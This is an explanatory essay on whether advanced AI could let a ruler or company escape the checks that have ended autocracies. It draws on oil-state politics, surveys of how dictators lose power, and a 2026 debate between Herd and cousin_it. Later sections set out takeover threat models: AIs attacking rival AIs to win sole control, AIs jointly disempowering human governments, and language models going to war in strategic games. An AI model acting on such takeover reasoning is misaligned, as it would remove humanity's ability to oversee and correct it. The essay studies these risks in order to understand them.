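Iran's shah fell in 1979, a few years after oil prices had quadrupled. Much of the oil money had gone to the armed forces, which failed to save the monarchy. Strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. The oil industry employed only a small part of the population, but the state depended on those workers because it depended on oil revenue.

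Foreign forces helped the ruler in Bahrain and the rebels in Libya, and this seems to have mattered more than how much either government had spent on its people. Iran's shah still had foreign backing but lost the army's support. These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. Kuwait and Qatar have far more oil per citizen than Iran ever had, so they could afford to be more generous. Monarchy alone doesn't protect a ruler either. By Yom and Gause's count, as many Arab monarchies have fallen since the 1950s as have survived.

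Gulf rulers also limited their generosity mainly to citizens, the people who could threaten them. Migrant workers do much of the work and outnumber citizens in several of these countries, but they can't vote, usually can't become citizens and received little or nothing from the 2011 packages.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine extend the comparison with oil states to AI. They argue that once AI did the work, companies as well as governments would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, even if nobody were malicious. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and to spread it widely, so that people keep some economic value.

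AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it could replace soldiers and officials as well as ordinary workers. Oil rulers can do without most people's work, but they still need soldiers, officials, foreign protectors and eventually an heir, and any of these can desert them. Libya's army split, and Iran's stood aside. A regime that used AI in place of soldiers and officials could not be deserted by either, so it might last longer than oil regimes have.

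Oil states can ignore their own people and still get rich because their income comes from foreigners, which is part of the definition of a rentier state that Ross uses. But an AI company that sells mostly to its own country's households and firms needs those customers to have money. Perhaps it could eventually sell mainly to other automated companies, or use its machines to produce whatever its owners want without selling anything. Until then, making most of the public destitute would damage its business.

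The comparison also depends on a country's institutions when the wealth arrives. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A study of 740 giant oil and gas fields, described in University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, found that discoveries protected leaders only in countries below a certain level of democracy, and protected completely unaccountable rulers almost twice as well as elected leaders with autocratic tendencies. Guyana, which recently made an enormous discovery, is a harder test than Norway because its institutions are weaker. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts, but the country began pumping oil only in 2019, so it is early to judge.

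Most leading American AI companies operate in a rich democracy, which counts against a simple forecast that the United States will resemble Saudi Arabia. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but its citizens kept their jobs and went on paying high taxes. No country has yet tested whether democratic institutions survive when most people neither work nor pay high taxes.

### How autocracies have ended

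Autocracies don't usually last long. In a 1999 review, the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person 15, and single-party regimes 23. A regime can outlast its ruler, since another general or party official may take over.

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined how autocrats since the Second World War had lost power when they didn't leave by the regime's own rules or die naturally. Among the 303 cases with a clear cause, the main danger was other members of the regime:

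| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders, usually in a coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The public directly caused about a fifth of these exits. Public opinion can also matter in a coup, because officers are more willing to move against an unpopular ruler. Still, loyal guards do more to help a ruler survive than a happy population does, and a ruler with perfectly loyal AI guards would already have dealt with the largest danger.

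Regimes usually survive a dictator's natural death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a regime that outlives its founder can later depart from what the founder wanted. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir in Spain, and within three years of Franco's death in 1975 Spain was a democracy. The Soviet Communist Party lasted seven decades, until a general secretary who had risen through its ranks introduced reforms that helped end its rule.

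### Whether AI could remove every cause

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work at least as well as a person, could remove all of these causes. They conclude that an institution run by such systems could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't say that anyone is likely to do this.

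The argument about succession is that software doesn't age, so a ruler could leave AI systems a detailed account of the regime's goals, or a simulation of the ruler's own mind if that becomes possible. A copy of the original system would keep the goals it was given, unlike a human heir, who has opinions of their own.

Coups and revolts require people to cooperate against the regime, and a regime staffed by AI that shares its goals has nobody inside it to organise a coup. The AI could also watch the public closely enough to stop an uprising before it began. This argument assumes that the AI is obedient.

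Finnveden and colleagues add the most on how values might drift. Computers can store many copies of a written goal and use error correction to repair damaged ones, so the goal needn't change over a very long time. The harder problem is that the AI systems applying the goal might gradually interpret it differently as they learn. The regime could keep untouched copies of the original systems and regularly ask them whether they approved of their successors' actions. It could also restart the successors from the originals, adding only the new knowledge they needed.

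Preserving an instruction exactly doesn't settle how to apply it. Franco's instructions would not have covered many questions that Spain faces today. An untouched copy of an old system has to judge events it was never built to understand, and whoever explains those events to it can influence its answer. Identical copies also share the same mistakes and security holes, whereas human officials fail in different ways.

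Defeat by a foreign power is the hardest cause to remove, because loyalty at home cannot prevent it. The strongest version of the argument therefore supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, or that one actor already dominates the rest. The Gulf monarchies are far from this position because they rely on the United States for their security. Atlantic Council's *How Monarchies End* (2023) lists the shrinking US military presence among the reasons for their rulers to worry about the future. A company or country that controlled AI at home but still had strong rivals would be similarly vulnerable.

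Lock-in also requires someone who wants it. A ruler might prefer to leave room to change their mind, and a ruling committee might never agree on which goals to make permanent. But a regime doesn't need to last a million years to matter to the people living under it. Preventing coups alone would make many autocracies last much longer.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Today's AI is much too weak for any of this, but governments already use it against protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, the paper used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more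 of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including commercial products, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

The study measures protests, so it can't show whether people who stay at home are content or afraid. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) deals more directly with why dictators placate people. Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone reasonably happy, while one with good surveillance can arrest the opponents and spend less on placating everyone else. As Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, local governments spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. If that pattern continues with better AI, regimes will have less need to placate people, and a secure regime could be less generous than the Gulf states were in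 2011.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

Surveillance still has limits. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, even though China had one of the most extensive camera networks in the world. Police later traced many of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. It might have had to do so anyway, because the virus was by then spreading so fast.

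## A 2026 debate on one secure ruler or many rivals

The autocrats in Svolik's data all had enemies who might overthrow them. A ruler with obedient superintelligence might be the first with no one to fear, so history can't show directly how such a person would behave. In 2026 Seth Herd, who had earlier compared the holders of advanced AI to players in a prisoner's dilemma, debated the question with a writer who uses the pseudonym cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each revising to answer the other. After about ten rounds they agreed to stop and publish, though they still disagreed.

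cousin_it and Herd both assumed the AI would be obedient. cousin_it argued that one or a few people commanding it would mistreat everyone else. Herd was more afraid of many people commanding it, and thought a single secure ruler would probably turn out well.

### Why a secure ruler might be kind

Herd starts from the claim that most people are "basically good", meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. Herd thinks powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but that most of them still meet this low standard. It attributes the terrible things rulers have done mainly to need, fear and ignorance.

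Some people in power did harm to gain or keep wealth. Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs, and King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Monarchs who lost the throne risked torture and death, often along with their families. Other rulers did harm because nobody told them the truth. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

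Herd argues that secure power "purifies". A ruler with obedient superintelligence could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, would have no rivals to fear, and could get an honest answer to any question. The ruler wouldn't need to start out wise, because there would be decades or centuries to talk things over with the AI and human critics. Herd expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, caring about everyone's welfare and letting people live as they chose, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

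If one person gains control of superintelligence and holds it for as long as they want, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good long-run outcome at 90–99%. Herd puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%, mostly because the ruler might be a sadist or have no empathy. These figures are Herd's own judgement, and Herd stresses how uncertain they are. They are based on a general reading of psychology, which Herd admits supports the argument only indirectly. Nobody has studied a perfectly secure ruler, and Herd's knowledge of Russian serfdom came entirely from asking AI models.

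The estimates also leave a lot out. A future counts as "good" if the people in it, and thoughtful people today, would mostly approve of it, so a future in which the public has no say can qualify. The estimates cover only the eventual outcome, and Herd accepts that the years before it could be rough. Even the low end of the range is a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster.

### Doubts that power improves people

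cousin_it also used Leopold as an example. He treated Belgians decently while his agents terrorised the Congolese, and the obvious difference is that the Congolese had no way to hold him to account. Herd's answer is that he wanted rubber. cousin_it's other example is the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need, but settlers wanted their land. Neither case shows a ruler being cruel with nothing to gain.

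But a ruler could harm people without wanting their property. cousin_it suggests that someone with a strong ideology might force gay people into conversion therapy or try to remake human nature. A ruler might also find humans disappointing and give the available space to newly created beings. Neither shortage nor threat would motivate these acts, and the ruler might not regard them as mistakes.

Defenders of Herd's position often say that a ruler could make everyone rich by giving away 1% of a vast fortune, so even a faint wish to help would be enough. But if resources are that plentiful, a ruler could also easily satisfy a faint wish to be obeyed or worshipped. People who are safe and rich still care a great deal about what others think of them. Herd accepts this, but expects most rulers to seek approval by doing good. A ruler could instead have the AI engineer everyone's admiration. Herd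 thinks this needn't be very harmful in itself, but it would silence the human critics who are supposed to help the ruler improve.

Another objection is that comfort would make the ruler complacent. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and nothing need ever go wrong for this ruler. One of Herd's critics imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for, never faces a challenge they didn't request, and matures only if they ask to. It's hard to predict what the child would become, and there is little reason to expect a wise adult. Herd relies on the ruler having centuries to start reflecting seriously. But in that time the ruler could also ask the AI for some other change to their mind, which might remove any wish to reflect.

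The AI would also shape the ruler's views, because it would choose which inconsistencies to point out and which books to recommend. It could lead the ruler to Confucianism or Christianity as easily as to utilitarianism, and the ruler might be equally happy with any of them. cousin_it doubts that rulers would accept an adviser that argued with them, and points to the US government, which demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. Herd replies that a superintelligent adviser would flatter the ruler only on request, and the ruler would remember having asked. But Herd concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, which could lead a ruler to ask for flattery.

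Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* supports the worry about flattery. A lone dictator might have only dependants for company, none of them willing to argue forcefully. Most of the improvement would come from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one, provided that they disagreed and talked to each other. Herd's prediction that reflection leads most people to similar values is also doubtful. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people's broad agreement today that health, wealth and autonomy are good is weak evidence that their deeper values will converge, and that past moral progress is weak evidence too.

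It also matters what kind of person gains power. Herd agrees that callous people are overrepresented among people in power, but notes that leaders often rise because others trust them. Herd also expects decent people to seize power if their AI tells them that the alternative is a permanent dystopia or everyone's death. Those seizing power would then include people who aren't ruthless, but anyone with a mistaken or biased AI would also have a noble reason for a coup.

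Xu found that Chinese counties provided fewer public goods once they had digital surveillance, which doesn't favour Herd's view either. But county officials still had to worry about their budgets and careers, so they were far from the position Herd has in mind.

### The danger of many powerful AIs

Herd would accept the risks of a single ruler because the alternative looks worse. The prisoner's dilemma in Herd's earlier essay assumed that whoever attacked first would probably win. In the 2026 debate, Herd explained more fully why the holders of advanced AI would not settle into a balance. A firearm gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but powerful AI is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because it can invent new weapons and build better AI. An arrangement that deterred attacks one year might therefore fail the next. Defenders would have to counter every new kind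 of attack, because an attacker would need only one gap to succeed.

The other way to keep the peace would be to stop people from building such weapons. As manufacturing and computing equipment became smaller and more efficient, people could hide it underground, under the sea or in orbit, and inspectors would have to watch almost everything. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid. Herd allows that many parties might share the job, using encryption and publicly verifiable AI systems that answer questions about security without revealing anything else. But Herd thinks existing proposals fall well short.

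This argument combines two dangers, mass destruction and takeover, that depend on different assumptions. An engineered virus could kill millions of people without making its creator a ruler. Taking over requires disabling every serious rival and surviving any retaliation, which is much harder than doing enormous damage. The threat of retaliation might keep the peace between states for a while, and Herd accepts that it could during a transition. So the case for expecting disasters in a world of many actors is stronger than the case for expecting the first attacker to win.

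cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons. If someone makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can find a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons even now. Critics object that this is a bet on defence winning in every field, when a single exception could be fatal. cousin_it concedes that an exception might turn up, but thinks that the harm from unchecked rulers is far more certain. How attack compares with defence is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between computer security and biology.

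Some of cousin_it's examples depend on police forces and intelligence agencies that have better AI than the public. There, people could use their own AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance, but the state could still overpower them. Herd warns that an actor strong enough to stop every dangerous weapon could probably also crush the public. Private AI might still make oppression harder, as some people hope private guns do. Herd doubts this, because a superintelligent propagandist could keep one person's sacrifice from inspiring anyone else.

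cousin_it's historical evidence for spreading power is that famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule, but stopped after independence. The economist Amartya Sen explained this by elections and a free press, which make it dangerous for a government to let people starve. If Sen is right, India is good evidence for giving people political power, but it doesn't show that everyone should own an AI capable of inventing weapons.

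Herd and cousin_it were comparing more than two arrangements, and they agree about one of them.

| | Herd | cousin_it |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler without rivals | Probably good in the long run, with a small risk of horror | Bad, because nothing stops the ruler from mistreating people |
| A few rival rulers | Much riskier, because rulers under threat may take drastic action | Bad, because rulers who spend on the public lose to those who don't |
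| Powerful AI in many people's hands | Unstable once the AI can invent decisive weapons | The best chance of a good future among these three |

Both would prefer none of these. They would rather nobody built superintelligence yet, or that developers built AI that acts on good values instead of obeying particular people. Herd also does not want to shut down today's open-weight models, or even the next generation, and objects only to spreading AI that could take over the world or threaten everyone in it.

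Herd would be undecided between concentrating and spreading control if not for the danger of disastrously disobedient AI, which grows as more developers race to build superintelligence. The debate mostly set that danger aside by assuming AI would be obedient. By Herd's own reasoning, then, someone who expected all AI to be obedient would have less reason to choose a single ruler.

### Tocqueville on mild despotism

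Even if Herd is right and the ruler is kind, people might lose something important. In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville described a despotism that would "degrade men without tormenting them". The Roman emperors could take anyone's life or property, but they lacked the information and officials to manage everyone's daily affairs, so their tyranny fell heavily on a few people and hardly touched most. Tocqueville feared a gentler government that would reach everybody. This "immense and tutelary power" would provide for people's needs, arrange their pleasures, manage their main concerns and keep them in "perpetual childhood".

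AI could supply the information and administration that the Roman emperors lacked. Tocqueville expected the government to be mild because he thought that in a society where nobody has much wealth or power, a tyrant finds few opportunities and the ruler's own desires stay modest. That reasoning may not apply to an AI monopoly, because a person who owned most of the world's productive machinery would live in the least equal society in history.

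Tocqueville thought that this despotism could coexist with elections, in which people would leave their dependence "just long enough to select their master". Hadshar describes a similar America, where voters choose the candidate who offers the best benefits. Tocqueville considered an elected guardian far better than an unaccountable person or body, but he called the combination of elections and despotism a "short-lived monster". He expected that people who had given up running their own affairs would soon choose their rulers badly, and that the nation would then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. If he was right, a placated democracy would not last in that form, but his argument gives no reason to think that a ruler who doesn't need elections would fall.

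Tocqueville argued that constant direction in minor matters wears down people's ability to think and act for themselves, while they have to obey on great matters only occasionally. A ruler who decided foreign policy alone but left people to run their own towns, schools and businesses might therefore do less of this damage. An AI that handled everybody's small decisions could do a lot of it, even in a country with no despot.

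### Pettit on living at another's mercy

If Herd's ruler left people alone, Tocqueville's complaint would mostly disappear. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a reason to object anyway. One person dominates another if they can interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, whether by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or threatening to do one of these things. An employer who can fire a worker for speaking about politics dominates that worker, who is therefore not free even if the employer always lets them speak. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced the idea to the Romans, whose standard illustration was a slave with a kindly master.

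If Herd's estimates are right, a secure ruler would probably not abuse people. Pettit agrees that people have more to worry about when abuse is more likely, but argues that they have a separate complaint as long as someone has the power to abuse them. Raising the chance of a good ruler from 90% to 99% would make people safer but, in Pettit's sense, no freer. Even if everyone in the Apex story were content, they would still be unfree in this sense, because a person can be under someone's power without knowing it.

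Pettit accepts government that citizens control together through a constitution that lets them leave, laws that treat similar cases alike, independent courts, elections and the right to challenge officials. A state passes his "tough-luck test" if someone who loses out, perhaps because the state builds a prison near their home, has good reason to see this as bad luck and not as ill will from the authorities. A secure ruler could promise to follow all the same rules, but the public couldn't enforce the promise.

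This doesn't settle the debate in cousin_it's favour. Pettit distinguishes living under someone's power from the chance that someone might gain it later, so people in a many-actor world aren't dominated just because one actor might eventually win. But a mugger can dominate a passer-by, and neighbours who could each kill everyone on the street would dominate each other too. Spreading dangerous AI without effective law could leave a person with thousands of potential masters. Pettit's argument supports sharing control over power, which is different from giving everyone dangerous AI.

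Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's ideas to superintelligent AI that rules in its own right. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow writes. Even if the AI consulted people before every decision, they would remain unfree if they couldn't stop it, because the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the same point about formal safeguards. A central bank can be independent without dominating anyone, in part because legislators can change its mandate, but a legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be worth little if people couldn't use it in practice.

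That paper argues that better institutions can't solve the problem when the AI's superior ability is what gives it power. They might solve it if humans control obedient AI, because the ruler would be an ordinary person with better tools, and a legislature or court with equally capable AI could act as a check. But that check has to be in place before the ruler becomes secure.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whom Pettit answers at length, thinks the real complaint is about being another person's inferior. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be superior to others in this sense, so an AI might be a less objectionable ruler than a human. Pettit reads Kolodny as implying that a powerful person could end the inferiority by refusing to use or endorse their power. Pettit thinks this would make no difference, because the person could still change their mind.

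### The case for a benevolent master

Someone who thinks only welfare matters might not mind any of this. They would value freedom because people usually know their own interests best, and would give it up to a ruler who knew those interests better. Herd adds that citizens of democracies have little say now. That is true of a single voter, whose ballot almost never decides an election. But voters together can remove a government, while the subjects of a perfectly secure ruler couldn't, even if all of them wanted to.

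Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues against Sparrow that a limited kind of domination is acceptable. If people should reject a friendly superintelligence because it could interfere with them at will, they should also hope that God doesn't exist, yet many people who value freedom hope that God does. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that tries to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation. An AI built so that it can never act against human interests would have to allow this. An AI with the power to overrule humans could stop it, which Luck thinks would clearly be the better future. Luck adds that parents dominate their children, and that taking this power away would deprive the children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to step in for the right reasons.

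The example works because the AI is right and everyone else is badly wrong. Luck isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be so reliable, and an executive or general with obedient AI would be an even worse candidate to rule. Parents have the advantage that they usually love their children, and their control ends when the children grow up.

A person who cares only about welfare still has a practical reason to want power. People with power can act if the ruler becomes cruel or makes an honest mistake about what they need. Giving up that power makes sense only for someone who trusts an estimate like Herd's.

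### How many people should hold power

Forethought estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million people should share control for the future to be close to the best possible. The estimate assumes that these people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

One of the models supposes that a few powerholders, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, have the right values and want to spread flourishing life through distant space. Rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is easygoing and cares mostly about what happens nearby. If B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential value, and close to nothing if there are neither. With N powerholders, of whom a share p are bodhisattvas and a share q are rivals, the expected result is:

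Expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single random ruler achieves about 0.01% of the potential value on average. A thousand powerholders achieve 9% and 10,000 achieve 43%, but no number of powerholders can achieve more than 50%. Forethought's guesses for how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million, so it is very uncertain how many powerholders it takes before adding more stops helping.

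Another benefit of having many actors is that they can bargain, whereas a lone ruler has nobody to bargain with. Suppose each person values a unit spent on their own project at 1, and a unit spent on something everybody likes a little at only m. Nobody would fund the shared good alone. But if all N people agree to contribute one unit each, everyone gives up 1 and gains N × m, so the deal is worthwhile once N exceeds 1/m. If m is 0.001, this takes more than a thousand people.

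More powerholders also mean a greater chance that one of them is a destroyer, someone willing and able to ruin everything. This is Herd's fear about spreading AI, and it lowers Forethought's estimate of the best number of powerholders. If destroyers make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people, adding powerholders in the first model helps only up to about 10,000. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage, whereas Herd expects AI to make it possible. In the model, people also buy and trade resources after the intelligence explosion, which assumes that they got through it without the war Herd expects.

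Herd's 90–99% and the model's 0.01% for a single ruler are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Forethought compares outcomes with the best possible use of the whole universe. A ruler who gave everyone on Earth a long and happy life but left the distant galaxies empty would score close to zero on that scale and very well on Herd's.

A million powerholders would be only about one person in 8,000, so nearly everyone alive today could lose all influence without reducing the moral diversity that the models count. A small group that seized power together would probably also be far less diverse than expected for its size, since its members might all come from one company or one administration. Forethought expects the best number of powerholders to be higher than its models indicate, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of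 people who tend to seize it.

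## The lag-attack-defence model of a leader and its rivals

Herd thinks that whoever first attacks with advanced AI will probably win, while cousin_it expects defences to keep up. A model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turns this disagreement into a comparison of a few lengths of time. It comes from *The Polarity Problem*, the draft that warned of humanity becoming a "civilian casualty" of wars between AI systems. The draft doesn't seem to have been published in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists no journal for it, but does list one for another paper by the same pair.

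### The condition for a single winner

The model has two AI systems that pursue their own goals and want the power to do so without interference. An attack permanently disempowers a rival unless the rival has already completed a defence, and a completed defence always works. The outcome depends on four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. It is the same for both systems.
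- Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so it is safe after LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if it gets there sooner:

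TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it drops out:

AT < LT + DT

Subtracting defence time from both sides gives AT − DT < LT. A follower three weeks behind survives only if preparing a defence takes at least three weeks less than preparing an attack. If defence takes as long as attack, any lead is enough.

The result that takeoff time makes no difference is surprising, because arguments for a single winner usually rely on a fast takeoff. Bostrom gave the example of a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The project reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI does most of the work of improving itself, and Bostrom thought this would give the project a decisive advantage. In the simple model, the leader's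 greater strength has no effect, because timing alone decides whether an attack succeeds.

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If the follower's takeoff is slower, the difference adds to its lag, and if the leader slows down to make its AI safe, the delay shortens the lag. A faster takeoff would probably also produce AIs that prepare attacks and defences faster, without changing the lag between them. An example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows how this can help the leader. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 days behind. The leader wins by one day, because the follower's defence isn't ready until day 101. If a shortage of resources makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is safe after 126. If better AI instead halves both times, the attack takes 50 days and the follower isn't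 safe until day 76.

### Turning the condition into a probability

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to calculate with guesses. One is to assign a probability to each possible ordering of the three remaining durations, from longest to shortest. In their example, lag probably lasts months, attack and defence take days, and defence probably takes about half as long as attack.

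| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The leader wins whenever lag or defence alone takes longer than attack. When attack takes longest, the outcome depends on whether lag and defence together take longer still, which we can't tell from the order alone. The orders in which the leader is certain to win have a combined probability of 92%, so the chance of a single winner is at least that high. The two orders in which lag is longest contribute 90 of those 92 percentage points, so the estimate mostly reflects the guess that rivals will be months apart while attacks take days.

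The other method assumes that each duration follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a given average and standard deviation. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. The average of this quantity is the average LT plus the average DT minus the average AT, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations.

In one example, lag averages 60 with a standard deviation of 3, attack 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and defence 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The combined quantity averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so zero is 17 standard deviations below the average and a single winner is practically certain. In the other example, lag averages 15 and attack 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, while defence stays the same. The combined quantity then averages −12 with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the chance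 of a single winner is about 0.003.

Such extreme answers require a lot of confidence in the guesses. If the standard deviations for lag and attack in the second example were 10 instead of 3, the same averages would give a chance of about 0.2.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour a single winner. They think attack is often quicker than defence in computer security because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, though heavy investment may favour defence. Lag is harder to guess. More developers would mean smaller gaps between them, but if progress came in unpredictable jumps, the first developer to make one could be far ahead for a while.

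### What changes when the assumptions do

The simple model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine in some detail what happens without the first four in the table below, but only sketch what would happen without the others.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Little: the leader still prefers to attack, and the follower rarely dares to |
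| Both act automatically | The leader also considers its chances and the cost of failure |
| Both know who is ahead | Each has more reason to defend |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to defeat every rival, so a single winner is less likely |
| Timing alone decides whether an attack works | Relative strength matters, and so does the shape of the takeoff |
| The AIs interact only once | Unclear, and left to later work |
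| Neither knows what the other has chosen | The leader has to consider that an attack may prompt a defence |
| The AIs can't bargain | Trade may be worth more than victory, which favours several survivors |

Once the leader can choose, the cost of a failed attack matters a great deal. Let p be its chance of winning, V the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if p × V + (1 − p) × F is greater than N, or equivalently if:

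p > (N − F)/(V − F)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to attack in nearly all cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty, which could be military or the loss of valuable trade. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and leaving the rival alone is worth 50. If a failed attack still leaves the leader with 40, it will attack whenever its chance of winning is above one in six. If retaliation makes failure worth −100, it will attack only when that chance is above three in four.

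Having more rivals makes it harder for the leader to win, because it has to beat all of them. If it had a 90% chance of beating each one and the results were independent, it would have a 59% chance of beating five and a 35% chance of beating ten. The results wouldn't be independent if all the rivals ran software with the same flaw, so the draft recommends variety among AI systems.

Some experimental evidence suggests that having more players doesn't make them cautious. In the attack games of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models always ended up at war when they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. Of 65 wars among more than two players, 51 had more than one player attacking at once, compared with 27 of 52 in the basic two-player game. These figures count only games that ended in war, so they don't show that war is more common with more players. A larger group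 is also more likely to contain two attackers by chance alone. Still, the figures don't fit well with a model in which one leader attacks and everyone else defends.

The assumption about bargaining is probably the most doubtful. War is costly, so rivals can usually both gain from a deal that reflects who would have won. The political scientist James Fearon explained that rational rivals may still fight because they have reasons to lie about their strength or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would apply to advanced AIs. The leader would still gain by attacking after the follower made concessions, so the follower has no reason to make them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to conflict between AI and humans, and considers both problems especially likely there. For example, AI capabilities are hard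 to measure, so each side could misjudge the other's strength.

The draft also relies on this assumption when it recommends giving each AI less information about its rivals, so that none can be sure of winning. If bargaining is possible, secrecy could instead cause a war, since each side might misjudge what the other would accept. AIs might also find ways to make promises they can't break, such as jointly building a system that enforces the deal. Several AIs bound this way would act much like a single controller, and people outside the deal might have no more say than under one AI.

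### Ten AIs with a 10% chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several AIs to survive because they think this would be safer for people. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values and doesn't merely obey its controller. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler, whereas if many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Those AIs could speak up for people, who might also keep some influence by joining coalitions.

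The expected share of power in friendly hands is 10% in both cases. A single winner holds all the power and has a 10% chance of being friendly. With ten independent AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is friendly, but only about a 0.015% chance that six or more are. Many AIs are therefore much safer than one if people need only a few powerful AIs on their side to survive, but much more dangerous if the majority can do as it likes with everyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long enough war could also make a single winner preferable.

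The draft's safety argument relies on coalitions between people and AIs, so the friendly minority has to be able to make deals. But the draft's model assumes that AIs can't keep agreements with one another. If they can, the nine unfriendly AIs can form a coalition too.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to expect this. Developers are likely to train their AIs in broadly similar ways, and that training could give the AIs reasons to undermine human control. The AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might then cooperate to disempower both governments, as they do in the other ending of *AI 2027*. They wouldn't need to share a goal, since each would gain from removing humans from power.

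Similar training also means the 10% chances aren't independent. If every AI has the same fault or none does, ten AIs are no more likely than one to include a friend. If there is a 50% chance that they all turn out the same way and a 50% chance that they are independent, the chance of at least one friend among ten falls from 65% to about 38%. Training AIs by different methods would make their faults less alike, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it could also make them harder to align with a single technique.

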